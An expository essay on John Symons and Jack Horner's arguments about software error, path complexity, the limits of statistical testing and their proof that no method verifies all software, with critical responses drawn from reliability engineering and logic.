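# John Symons and Jack Horner on Software Error and the Limits of Verification

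## What is software intensive science, and how is it supposed to differ from other science?

Software intensive science is research that depends on computer programs too large for anyone to test completely. Examples include climate simulations and the simulations the United States relies on to check its nuclear weapons without test explosions. The philosopher John Symons and his co-author Jack Horner gave the term this meaning in *Software Intensive Science* (2014). They argued that such research carries a kind of uncertainty that older science did not, because nobody can work out where the errors in its programs lie and how often they occur.

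Symons has been a professor of philosophy at the University of Kansas since 2012. Horner had published on large scientific programs and on simulated star clusters, and he listed a Los Alamos address in 2014 and a Kansas affiliation later. They answered their first critics in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science* (2014). In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2016 draft, published as a book chapter in 2017), they extended the argument from human scientists to any finite inquirer. They surveyed measured error rates in *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering* (2019) and offered a proof that no method can verify all software in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019, in a journal volume dated 2020). Symons's publication list (2022) also includes a 2020 paper with Horner on engineering standards for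 epidemiological models.

### Programs, paths and errors

A computer carries out most of a program's instructions in order, but at a branch it tests a condition, and the result determines which instruction comes next. In an example from the 2014 paper, line 5 tests whether a mass is below 10 units. If it is, the computer jumps to line 100; if not, it continues to line 6. A path is one complete route through a program's branches, and this program has two. Symons and Horner call the number of possible paths a program's path complexity.

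Whether a program is correct depends on what it is meant to do. A specification states this, and verification means determining whether the program satisfies it. Horner and Symons use the Apollo programme to illustrate what belongs in a specification. Sending a man to the moon by 1969 and bringing him back alive is a requirement, while the choice of a Saturn rocket concerns how to meet it.

Software testers also distinguish faults, which are defects in a program, from failures, which are wrong results when the program runs. A fault can go for years without causing a failure if no input triggers the path it is on. Symons and Horner do not use the word "error" in quite the same way throughout. In the 2016 draft, prompted by a reviewer, they say they are concerned with errors driven by faults. In the 2019 paper on verification, they define an error as a failure to satisfy the specification.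 "Error distribution" can therefore mean either where the defects are in a program or how often it gives wrong results, and someone could know the rate of wrong results quite well without knowing where the defects are.

### Counting the paths

Each two-way branch in a sequence doubles the number of paths through a program, so two branches give four paths and three give eight. A program of M lines with one branch every N lines has M/N branches and therefore 2^(M/N) paths. Symons and Horner estimate that real software averages about one branch per ten lines. At that rate, a program of 1,000 lines has 100 branches and 2^100 paths, or about 10^30.

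Suppose a team could design, run and analyse one test every second, which Symons and Horner consider faster than people can manage. Testing every path through a 1,000-line program would still take 10^30 seconds. They take the lifetime of the universe to be ten billion years, or roughly 10^17 seconds, so the testing would last about 10^13 lifetimes. Even if each test took only the three billionths of a second that light needs to cross one metre, they calculate in the 2016 draft that the testing would last about 10,000 lifetimes. By their account, almost all modern scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines, and for a program of that length the formula gives a number of paths with about 1,500 digits.

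The formula is an estimate that can be too high or too low. It holds when branches follow one another and the two arms of each branch rejoin before the next. It is too high for a chain of 100 conditions in which the computer stops at the first true one, which has only 101 paths. It is also too high when a program tests the same condition twice and nothing has changed in between, because half of the apparent paths can never run. Loops can make the estimate too low, as Symons and Horner note in the verification paper. A ten-line program that repeats a single two-way branch 27 times can have more than 130 million paths. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to the number of paths in any particular program, though for large, ordinary programs that number is astronomical on any reasonable assumption.

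Programmers already had a well-known measure of branching. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, derived it from the graph of a program's decisions, and adding instructions that involve no decision doesn't change it. It counts independent paths, a basic set that can be combined to produce all the others. A program with 100 two-way branches in a row has 10^30 possible paths, but its McCabe measure is only 101.

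The gap matters because some faults show up only in combination. In a program with two branches, one arm of the first might set a quantity to zero and one arm of the second might divide by it. McCabe's number is three, and a tester could choose three independent paths that all work: one through neither of these arms, one through only the first, and one through only the second. The fourth path, through both, crashes, and only path complexity counts it. But McCabe's measure has the advantage that a tester can actually run 101 tests.

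### The argument of 2014 and its threshold

The thesis of the 2014 paper is that no effective method exists for characterizing the error distribution of programs longer than a few hundred lines. An effective method, in the logician's sense that the authors adopt, is a finite list of exact instructions that always ends and always gives the right answer for its class of problems. They reach the thesis in four steps:

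1. In a science that uses no software, researchers can describe the distribution of errors at least partly by statistical inference, drawing a random sample and reasoning from it to the whole. A sample of about 100 is typically enough.
2. Where software plays an essential part, nobody can be sure that statistical inference applies, because programs branch and the theory's conditions make no allowance for branching.
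3. Without statistics, the only effective method left is to test the program, and in general to test every path.
4. Testing every path is not feasible beyond about 10^8 paths, and most scientific programs have far more.

The second step matters because sampling is the obvious alternative to testing everything. The conclusion is narrower than it first sounds. In their reply to critics, Horner and Symons restate it as saying that there is no *known* effective method for characterizing the error distribution, where "characterizing" means stating all the necessary and sufficient conditions that describe it. A research group could fall well short of that and still have good grounds to trust its program for the job at hand. In a note to the 2016 draft, they deny that sciences that use software are less reliable than those that don't. They think nobody has the information to make the comparison.

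Symons and Horner also use the figure of 10^8 to define software intensive science, which is any science that requires a program with at least 100 million possible paths. They justify the number by saying that a typical 300-line program has 2^30 paths, "or roughly 10^8", and that this is the most anyone could test in five to ten years, which they consider a reasonable limit given how science is funded.

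The arithmetic is off by a factor of ten. 2^30 is 1,073,741,824, which is about 10^9, not 10^8. At one test a second, the tests would take 34 years, whereas 10^8 tests would take a little over three. Five to ten years is enough to test a program with 27 or 28 branches, or 270 or 280 lines. The same error appears in the 2016 draft.

It does no harm to the main point, because under exponential growth a factor of ten corresponds to only three or four branches, or some 33 lines of code. A machine that ran and judged a million tests a second would raise the limit from about 280 lines to about 480. The calculation does show that the boundary is a practical one. It depends on the speed of testing and the length of a grant, and it separates a program with 26 successive branches from a program with 27. Symons and Horner say that nothing in their paper is sensitive to the exact figure, which is fair.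 But they also call the distinction "epistemically fundamental", and it is odd for a fundamental difference in knowledge to depend on the budget.

### Old problems or new ones

Philosophers were already arguing about whether computers had changed anything of philosophical interest. In 2009, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss concluded in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". One of their examples is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. A physicist can solve the equation of motion by hand if the hinge is locked, but only a computer can approximate the solution if the hinge is free. Yet the symbols for angle, position and momentum refer to the same things in both cases, so the relation between the equation and the world has not changed. They say that whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution is a purely mathematical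 question.

Frigg and Reiss did concede that computation brings an old difficulty into scientific modelling, where it is new. When a model that scientists can solve by hand fails to fit the data, its assumptions must be wrong, barring a simple slip in the solution. When a computed model fails, the trouble may lie in the assumptions or in the calculation, and when it succeeds, two mistakes may have cancelled out. Frigg and Reiss recognise this as a form of the problem named after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists cannot tell from a failed prediction alone which of the assumptions behind it is false.

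Symons and Horner accept much of this. They grant that the topics philosophers had discussed so far are not unique to simulation, but they think the novelty lies in software itself. Their argument bears on the point that Frigg and Reiss conceded. If researchers could check the calculation completely, they would know what to blame, but the path count is a reason to think that they cannot check it completely by testing.

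Frigg and Reiss could still class the path count as a mathematical matter. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, had defended the novelty of simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) answers this move by pointing out that mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems have had large philosophical consequences. He considers epistemic opacity the new feature of simulation, meaning that no human being can know all the steps that matter between a model and its output. Path complexity measures something close to this, but a program can be opaque even if it has only one path. For example, no one could follow by hand a program that performs a trillion multiplications in a fixed order.

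### Does science without software have only one path?

The 2014 paper contrasts software intensive science with classical physics. Newton's theory of motion and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism contain no if-then statements in their standard forms, so Symons and Horner assign each a path complexity of 1. They suggest that such theories are satisfying partly because they lack branching.

This compares the statement of a law with a program that applies one. Newton's law of gravitation has no branches as written, but scientists predict how a star cluster will behave by applying the law with programs such as nbody6. This gravity simulator has about 30,000 lines, and the same paper cites it as an example of careless arithmetic. At one branch per ten lines, nbody6 has 2^3000 paths, or about 10^903. The path complexity of Newtonian gravity is therefore 1 or about 10^903, depending on whether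 one counts the law or its use. Applying the law by hand also involves branches, because an astronomer has to decide which bodies to ignore, whether an approximation is good enough, and what to do if it is not.

Symons and Horner's later example is better because it at least compares one practice with another. In the 2019 verification paper, they describe someone who measures an object's temperature with a simple thermometer and treats the spread of the readings statistically. But in the 2016 draft they also say that their result holds for rule-governed procedures of any kind, including the protocols and division of labour of big science. If so, the distinction is between inquiry with a great many branching steps and inquiry with few, rather than between science with software and science without it. Software is then the most extreme case of inquiry with many branching steps.

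### Angius on induction, Primiero on laws and code

Two philosophers of computing published sympathetic comments alongside the original paper. Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, agreed with the main argument but doubted that the problem it describes is special to software. On this view, a program's untested paths are like the unobserved cases of a law of nature. Scientists who test a law observe some cases and infer the rest, but however many cases agree with the law, the next might not. Philosophers call this the problem of enumerative induction.

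Horner and Symons replied mostly to another part of his comment, about automatic methods for checking programs and whether those methods apply to software or only to models of it. On the general parallel, they said that the two kinds of science of course have similarities, such as the need for experiment, and that they meant their definition only to mark a difference in how much each depends on software. They did not explicitly discuss induction.

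Symons and Horner could have answered that a physicist who has timed a pendulum released at 10 degrees and at 11 has good reason to expect nothing strange at 10.5, because nature tends to vary smoothly. In a program, two nearly equal inputs can fall on opposite sides of a branch and set off quite different instructions, so success with one is weaker evidence about the other. But paths through the same program share most of their code, so a test of one path also tests much of the code in its neighbours. When Symons and Horner write in the 2014 paper that "we know nothing" about how a car's airbag software behaves at speeds outside the tests, they treat that shared code as no evidence at all. By the same standard, physicists would know nothing about the pendulum at 10.5 degrees. The two kinds of science then differ in how much a tested case reveals about an untested one, which is a matter of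 degree and will vary from program to program.

Giuseppe Primiero, the other commentator, thought the contrast went deeper than Symons and Horner had said. In *On the ontology of the computing process and the epistemology of the computed* (2014), he observed that laws of nature describe what anyone can know of the world under general conditions, while code seems to describe what a particular user can do with it under local ones. People judge an algorithm, unlike a law of nature, by its speed, consistency and availability. They also have to trust the parts of a computation they cannot see. Primiero added that many different programs can address the same scientific problem, and that if-then statements matter less in some programming languages than in others.

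Horner and Symons had already answered the point about languages in the 2014 paper, which notes that every general-purpose language must be able to express the equivalent of an if-then statement. They responded cautiously to the larger contrast. The path complexity of a given program is a definite number, they wrote, and it limits testing equally for every user. They did not want to describe the arrival of software as a move from objectivity to dependence on the user. In their view, truth, objectivity and simplicity remain the standards for scientists who work with large programs, but software changes how far those scientists can meet them.

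## Can testing show how often a large program goes wrong?

The 2014 argument depends on ruling out sampling. Symons and Horner give two reasons why sampling will not work, one about the mathematical idea of a random variable and the other about sample size.

### The case against sampling

Statistical inference works with random variables, which are quantities whose values depend on chance, such as the number rolled on a die. Symons and Horner write that random variables "admit of no conditionality", where "conditionality" means the if-then structure of programs. They therefore doubt that statistical inference applies to software errors.

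Symons and Horner's second reason assumes that the theory does apply. Researchers might then want to test whether a program's errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Symons and Horner give the required sample size as K = a^D, where D is the number of paths and a depends on the confidence level. For 90% confidence they set a at 100. A program with one path then needs a sample of 100, a program with two paths needs 10,000, and the smallest program in software intensive science, with 10^8 paths, needs 100^100,000,000. Researchers would also have to check that the sample was random. By their estimate, this would take about 100^100,000,000 seconds even if each check took only as long as light takes to cross the radius of an electron.

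According to Horner and Symons, Angius and Primiero both accepted the specific results of the 2014 paper, so the objections that follow come from neither of them. These objections require only textbook probability.

The payoff of a bet that pays five dollars if a die shows six and costs one dollar otherwise is a random variable, even though its definition contains an if-then rule. A tester can treat a program the same way, assigning 1 to every input on which it fails and 0 to every other input. The formal definition that Symons and Horner cite in the 2016 draft requires, roughly, that the inputs with a given value form a set that has a probability. When there are finitely many inputs, every set of them has a probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of its members. A computer with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so "fails or does not fail" is always a random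 variable, however many branches the program has. This also holds for programs that never stop if the specification sets a time limit, because exceeding the limit counts as a failure.

In 2014, Symons and Horner wrote that statistical inference needs only some aspect of the error distribution to be expressible in random variables. The failure rate is such an aspect, so it meets their standard.

The sample formula has a different problem. It requires 10,000 tests for a program with two paths, although two tests would cover both. For a program with 10^8 paths, it requires a number of tests with about 200 million digits, although 10^8 tests would cover every path. Paths are the members of the population that the tester samples, whereas the formula would make sense if each path were a separate dimension and the tester had to cover every combination of values along all of them. The sample needed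 to estimate a proportion hardly depends on the size of the population, so an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one.

### Estimating one failure rate

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its runs, and a tester runs it on inputs drawn independently and at random from those that users will supply. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees that many runs without a failure can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, because if the rate were p or higher, that many runs would all succeed at most 5% of the time.

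For p = 1/10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 failure-free runs, which take a little over eight hours at one test a second. The calculation does not depend on the number of paths. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin 2015) gives the same figure for safety software that acts on demand, and 46,000 runs for 99% confidence.

Software failures can be treated as random even though a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from the program's inputs. Software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the start, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its failures are unpredictable too.

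### Soak testing and the conditions of use

In their 2019 paper on verification, Symons and Horner discuss "soak testing", the engineers' term for running a program over some period, recording its errors and analysing them statistically. They grant that it has much merit but make two objections. First, soak testing exercises only a tiny fraction of the paths in a large program. Second, the statistics describe the behaviour people observed during the test period, and nobody can fully work out how that behaviour relates to the code.

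The first objection does not affect the estimate, which covers failures on all paths, tested or not, in proportion to how often users take them. If more than one run in 10,000 took a faulty path, 30,000 random runs would have had at least a 95% chance of hitting one. Rarer failures remain possible, and how much they matter depends on the application. Symons and Horner's 2014 example is a pacemaker that might disturb the heart's rhythm if it entered an untested path. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so a pacemaker that failed on one beat in 10,000 would fail about ten times a day.

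The second objection is right about faults, because nobody can tell from 30,000 successful runs which lines of the program are defective. This matters when users start to supply different inputs, since the old failure rate no longer holds. An engineer who knew where the faults were could work out a new rate, but would otherwise have to start testing again. Symons and Horner made a similar point in 2014, when they allowed that testers may sometimes be able to certify a program for conditions identical to those of the tests.

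Ladkin, a safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, is just as strict. In one of his examples, a particular combination of inputs switches a safety program into maintenance mode. That combination never appears in the operating records, but a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, and the program fails despite its clean record. Ladkin also requires that testers detect every failure and that each run be independent of earlier ones, usually because the program returns to a fixed starting state. Some protection systems in nuclear power plants meet this last condition. An operating system has almost no chance of meeting it, because everything that happens between startup and shutdown counts as one long input, and the same input almost never occurs twice.

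Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reaches a similar view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

For scientific software, the hardest of Ladkin's conditions to meet is that testers detect every failure. A tester can see whether a protection system shut down a reactor. But researchers run a climate simulation because they do not already know the answer. They can compare some of its output with past records, but nobody can tell whether much of the rest is wrong. This is a better argument for Symons and Horner's conclusion than the ones about random variables and sample size, but it does not depend on branching, since it would apply equally to a program with a single path.

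### Where testing runs out

Testing also fails when the required failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, write that life-critical systems have traditionally had to meet a failure probability of around 10^-7 to 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just met the 10^-9 figure for a ten-hour mission would fail on average once in 10^10 hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of about 114 years to see a failure.

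Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction, 11% after the second, 0.3% after the third and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the strictest standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

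The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs, so that the system goes wrong only if two versions fail on the same input. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, the system would fail on about three inputs in 10^12. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Engineers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which would again take thousands of years of testing.

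Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered whether engineers could combine test results with other evidence, such as the structure of the system and the quality of the engineering. The combination supports stronger claims than testing alone, but they are still not strong enough. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

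The obstacle is that failures are rare compared with the number of runs a tester can manage. None of these calculations involves the number of paths. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time for the same strict standard falls from over a million years to 16 days if the system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Either test time could apply to a program of any length.

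### An inquirer without human limits

In the 2016 draft, Symons and Horner call the finite inquirer a post-human agent because it has no human limits of speed or lifespan. Its only constraints are mathematics (including statistical theory), the speed of light and the finite lifetime of the universe. Symons and Horner argue that even this agent could not, in general, characterize the distribution of errors in software.

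One premise of Symons and Horner's argument is that programmers can always write code whose errors fit no random variable, and might accidentally attach it to a well-behaved program. A finite sample could miss this code, they argue, so a tester could never know that statistical inference applied. They give no example of such code, and none exists for a finite set of inputs. A sample can miss a faulty part of a program, but the confidence level already allows for this. If users enter the faulty part once in 10,000 runs, there is a 5% chance that 30,000 random runs would all miss it.

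Without statistics, the agent has to test every path. In 2014, Symons and Horner considered whether a test harness, a program that runs other programs and checks their results, could do this. They argued that someone must test the harness too, and that no general method exists for producing harnesses automatically.

The 2016 draft adds an argument against running the tests in parallel. The results of M tests have to reach one place, and Symons and Horner put the minimum time for this at about Md/c, where d is the average distance and c is the speed of light, so the time grows without limit as M grows. But this adds up the journeys as if each result had to arrive before the next could leave. Results that leave together from the same distance arrive together, after a time of d/c, and machines along the way can combine them. Symons and Horner also point out that nobody can split the test of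 a climate simulator into anything smaller than a complete run, but separate runs can still go on separate machines.

The draft's simpler comparison is more convincing. A program of a million lines has about 10^30,000 paths, while the known universe has fewer than 10^100 fundamental particles. No physical machine could test every path, even in parallel.

This still doesn't rule out that a finite agent could characterize the errors. Symons and Horner's second premise is that statistical inference and exhaustive path testing are the only candidate methods known to date. That is a claim about what humans know, and an agent without human limits might know other methods.

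Symons and Horner use their conclusion to argue against Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who held that inquiry, if properly conducted, approaches a fixed result, and who defined truth in terms of that result. They argue that finite inquirers can get past their natural limits only with rule-governed tools such as software, and that the more they use such tools, the less they can control for error. They conclude that philosophers should study the trade-offs inquirers face instead of basing arguments on what inquiry would reach if it continued indefinitely.

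A follower of Peirce could answer that the limit of inquiry was always an idealization. With unlimited time, even a slow tester would get through any finite number of paths. The universe may end before inquirers reach the fixed result, but that doesn't mean there isn't one. Estimating a failure rate is a small example of the convergence Peirce had in mind, since an estimate from random runs tends towards the true rate as the runs accumulate.

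### Programs built from parts

In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (2015), Julian Newman of Birkbeck College grants that checking every path is impossible but calls it "unnecessary in well architected software". He was arguing against the philosophers of simulation Humphreys, Lenhard and Winsberg, but his objection applies to any argument based on the number of paths.

Newman argues that engineers manage a large program by dividing it into components that they can understand and correct separately. For example, a program with 100 successive branches has about 10^30 paths. If engineers can divide it into ten components with ten branches each, every component has 1,024 paths, and they can test all of them with 10,240 tests. Testing them separately is sound only if the components affect one another solely through connections that the engineers have specified and checked.

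As evidence, Newman cites a 2011 study in which Li and colleagues examined the defect records of a large commercial system over six releases and 17 years. He gives the details in a second paper from the same year, *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects within one component, and they were six to eight times more likely to remain from one release to the next. About 80% of the defects that spanned components were in 20% of the components.

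That concentration counts against Symons and Horner, because engineers can learn much about where faults lie without testing every path. But the evidence comes from one system and from defects that someone eventually found. The most stubborn defects also crossed the boundaries between components, and engineers are likely to miss such defects when they check each component separately. Climate models may be especially exposed to this problem. Lenhard and Winsberg say that the models' modules interact so continually that nobody can define clean boundaries between them. Newman blames this largely on poor engineering practice, though he accepts that the blurred boundaries may make the models more realistic.

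### A known average and unknown faults

Symons and Horner themselves use measurements of error in large programs. They report that in 1997 Les Hatton examined about 15 randomly chosen scientific programs, each with at least 50,000 lines, and found that their results had at most one reliable digit, whatever the field, though the output often displayed seven or more. Symons and Horner give the example of a nuclear reactor whose coolant must stay between 500 and 525 degrees Fahrenheit. Software with one reliable digit could only place the temperature between 400 and 600 degrees, which is too imprecise to show whether the coolant is within the safe range.

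Symons and Horner report that Hatton later found that randomly generated sequences of instructions also tend towards one reliable digit as they get longer, and that the tendency is already clear at 15,000 lines. They take the results as a warning that programmers must actively manage numerical error, not as evidence that large programs cannot be accurate. They also warn that adding code to check for errors creates new paths that also need testing. Still, drawing a lesson about scientific software from 15 randomly chosen programs is a statistical inference about software errors.

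To survey error rates, Horner and Symons searched about 100 papers published since 1970 in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, a leading journal. They found 11 that met their criteria, which included data on at least five projects. Horner also analyzed the Linux operating system, without its kernel, using a tool that scans code for suspect statements without running it. The rates ranged from 0.5 to 3 errors per hundred lines. Horner and Symons put the average at one to two and stress how little it changed over 40 years despite the industry's efforts to reduce it.

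The figures are rough. A simple average of the 12 entries is two errors per hundred lines, the top of the range that Horner and Symons give. One of the 11 papers offers only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Only three entries include a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rates vary, and it ranges from half the average to slightly more than the average. It is also unclear when the errors were counted. According to the text, they were found after the software went into use, but the table's heading refers to the end of system testing.

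An average error rate can be stable even if we don't know where the errors are. An insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. Two errors per hundred lines would mean about 1,000 errors in a program of 50,000 lines, but we couldn't tell from the average which lines they are on or how often the program will fail. In Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, two corrections cut the failure rate from 98% to 0.3%, so the harm depends heavily on which faults a program has.

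The survey is harder to reconcile with the claim that statistical inference may not apply to software errors. Horner and Symons calculate averages and standard deviations, and note that a sample of ten is often enough for a t test, a standard test for averages. They also propose an experiment in which teams of students would classify errors in different ways and researchers would compare the resulting error rates statistically. They could reply that the survey samples projects, while the 2014 argument was about paths within a single program, and that the figures include only detected errors. But a tester can also sample runs of a single program and estimate its failure rate under the conditions of use in those runs, even without finding any of its faults.

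## Is there a proof that no method can verify all software?

Testing a program, however long it goes on, cannot rule out failures too rare to show up in the tests. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification, could in principle rule them out. In their 2019 paper on verification, Symons and Horner argue that no method, including this one, can verify all software.

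They call the program S and its specification H, and they list five demands on a general method for determining whether S satisfies H:

- D1: its cost grows less than exponentially with the size of the problem.
- D2: it does not depend on inspiration.
- D3: a machine can carry it out.
- D4: it can handle programs that run at the same time.
- D5: it finishes in finite time.

Testing every path fails D1, because the number of paths doubles with each branch. Symons and Horner say the hand-made proofs that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare pioneered in the 1960s fail D1 to D4. Model checking, which automatically searches a description of a system's states for violations of a specification, meets all five demands for some systems. Symons and Horner say their own proof shows that no method can meet D5 in every case.

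### What Turing and Rice had already proved

Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm solves the verification problem in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a program G that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. Given its own text, G would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. "The program eventually stops" is a possible specification, so the verification problem has no general algorithm either.

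Rice's theorem, which follows from Turing's result, covers almost anything a specification might require of a program's output. For example, the blogger pron explains in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its output is always the square of its input. Brain and Polgreen (2024) explain in *A Pyramid Of (Formal) Software Verification* that no verification tool can meet all three of these goals for all programs and specifications: be fully automatic, miss no bugs and raise no false alarms. Meeting two of them is easy, since a tool that rejects every program is automatic and misses no bugs, though it raises false alarms on correct programs.

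These theorems don't rule out verifying any particular program, and they assume unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle an observer could always find out which. But Brain and Polgreen point out that a computer with only 640 kilobytes of memory has up to 2^5,242,880 states, which is effectively infinite.

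Symons and Horner wanted a proof independent of the halting problem because an engineer might dismiss that problem as a self-referential special case and exclude such tasks. Rice's theorem already meets this objection, since it also applies to tasks that aren't self-referential, such as squaring a number. But Symons and Horner wanted a limit that would hold "even were the Halting Problem solvable". Their claim is also much stronger than Turing's or Rice's. They write that "no software that is required to implement arithmetic" can be completely verified, which would rule out success with even one such program.

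### The six steps

The proof uses Robinson arithmetic, which is ordinary arithmetic without the principle of induction. Its few axioms describe zero, the successor of a number (the next one), addition and multiplication. A logical model of these axioms is any mathematical structure in which they are all true. The standard model is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Another model adds one object, ∞, which is its own successor and gives ∞ when added to anything.

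Two models are isomorphic if they have the same structure and differ only in the names of their objects. A homomorphism is a looser match. It maps the objects of one model to objects of another in a way that respects the operations, so that the sum of two objects goes to the sum of their counterparts. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To verify that S satisfies H, one must verify that every model of H has a homomorphism to some model of S.
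2. Almost all business and scientific software has to do arithmetic, so H includes at least Robinson arithmetic.
3. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, axioms of this kind that are true in one infinite structure are true in structures of every infinite size. There are infinitely many infinite sizes, and structures of different sizes cannot be isomorphic, so H has infinitely many different models.
4. The people who wrote S may have made mistakes, so nobody can presume anything about it. Each model of H therefore needs a separate check.
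5. Each check takes at least some minimum time.
6. Infinitely many checks take infinite time, so the verification never ends.

### One derivation covers every model

The objections to these steps that follow rest on textbook logic, not on a published reply to the paper.

The main mistake is in step 4. Whatever follows from a set of axioms is true in every model of those axioms. For example, the axioms of Robinson arithmetic imply that 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1, that 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0, and that 2 + 0 is 2. So 2 + 2 is 4 in every model, including the natural numbers and the model with ∞, and nobody has to check the models one at a time.

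A single derivation can also establish what step 1 requires. If the sentences that describe S follow from H, then every model of H is a model of S, and the homomorphism maps each object to itself. We don't need to assume that S is free of mistakes, because if a mistake made one of those sentences false in some model of H, there would be no valid derivation.

Step 1 is also too strict. Suppose a specification requires only that the output be a number larger than the input, and a program returns the input plus one. Any engineer would accept the program. But the specification also has a model in which the output is the input plus two. For input 0, the output is 2 in that model and 1 in every model of the program. A homomorphism has to send 0 to 0 and 2 to 2, so none exists, and the program fails Symons and Horner's test. The usual test goes in the other direction. As Brain and Polgreen put it,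 every possible run of the program must be one that the specification allows.

Step 2 doesn't fit real computers very well. In Robinson arithmetic, 0 is not the successor of any number, but in the 32-bit arithmetic that many programs use for whole numbers, adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 gives 0. An accurate specification of such a program would describe this finite arithmetic. Symons and Horner allow that testers can handle arithmetic on a small finite range, but they doubt that scientists would accept the restriction. Scientists already accept a finite range whenever they use fixed-size numbers, although that range is usually too large to test in full.

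The limit would also disappear if the halting problem could be solved. A program could test an adding program on every input, for longer and longer times, and stop if it ever found a wrong sum. Anyone who could tell whether this search stops would know whether the adding program ever gives a wrong sum.

### A weaker criterion and Gödel's theorem

A reviewer of the 2019 paper suggested a way around the proof. Two models are elementarily equivalent if exactly the same sentences are true in both. According to the reviewer, all models of Robinson arithmetic are elementarily equivalent, so if the criterion required elementary equivalence instead of a homomorphism, checking one model would be enough. Symons and Horner call the new criterion Q′ and concede that their limit does not apply to it, but they give reasons for rejecting it.

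One reason is that a specification may be meant to cover every model, including the non-standard ones. Symons and Horner also argue that elementary equivalence changes nothing for finite models, which are isomorphic if they are elementarily equivalent, and is too weak for infinite models, which can be elementarily equivalent and still differ in structure. Only the infinite case matters here, because Robinson arithmetic has no finite models. But elementarily equivalent models agree on every sentence of their language, including those in any specification written in it, so one cannot satisfy the specification while the other violates it.

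The reviewer's premise is false, however, because "No number is its own successor" is true of the natural numbers and false in the model with ∞. Checking that a statement is true in one model therefore doesn't show that it is true in the others, but deriving it from the axioms does, whether or not the models are equivalent.

Symons and Horner also offer a variant of their proof for readers who want to exclude non-standard models. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there is a sentence G that Robinson arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Adding either G or its negation to the axioms therefore gives a consistent theory. The two theories have different models, and repeating the construction produces infinitely many models. Symons and Horner say that all these models are "standard" and contain only the natural numbers.

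That cannot be right, because Gödel's sentence is true of the natural numbers, so a theory that includes its negation has only non-standard models. Mathematicians can label the objects of such a model 0, 1, 2 and so on, but its addition and multiplication will differ from the usual ones. There is only one standard model, apart from such relabelling, so excluding the non-standard ones leaves one model to check. The variant also contradicts the reviewer's premise, which Symons and Horner did not dispute, because G is true in some of these models and false in others.

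Gödel's work limits verification in another way, because any given set of axioms leaves some facts about programs unprovable. Pron describes a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but nobody can prove this from ZFC alone. Stefan O'Rear built a version about as long as a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. So a particular set of axioms can be too weak to prove how even a short program behaves, though this is far from showing that the same is true of every program that uses arithmetic.

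### Many paths, few steps

Symons and Horner's other argument against verification is based on the number of paths through a program, but a proof does not have to check the paths one by one. For example, a program might set x to 0 and then run 100 statements of the form "if b then add 1 to x", reading a new value of b before each. This program has 2^100 paths. Whether b is true or false, each statement raises x by at most 1. Since x starts at 0, applying this argument to each of the 100 statements in turn proves that x never exceeds 100.

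The proof gets even shorter if the programmer writes the 100 statements as a loop. The claim that x is at most the number of rounds completed is true at the start, and each round preserves it. An argument about one round therefore covers any number of rounds. Brain and Polgreen call such a claim an inductive invariant and consider it both the main strength and the main drawback of Hoare's method. Often a person has to think of the invariant, and D2 forbids that kind of inspiration.

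Some questions about the same kind of program are much harder. Suppose each statement adds a different large number to x instead of 1, and the specification says that x must never end up equal to a target value. Checking this means finding out whether any selection of the 100 numbers adds up to the target. This is the subset sum problem, and no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on the property being checked as well as the number of paths.

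### Static analysis and model checking

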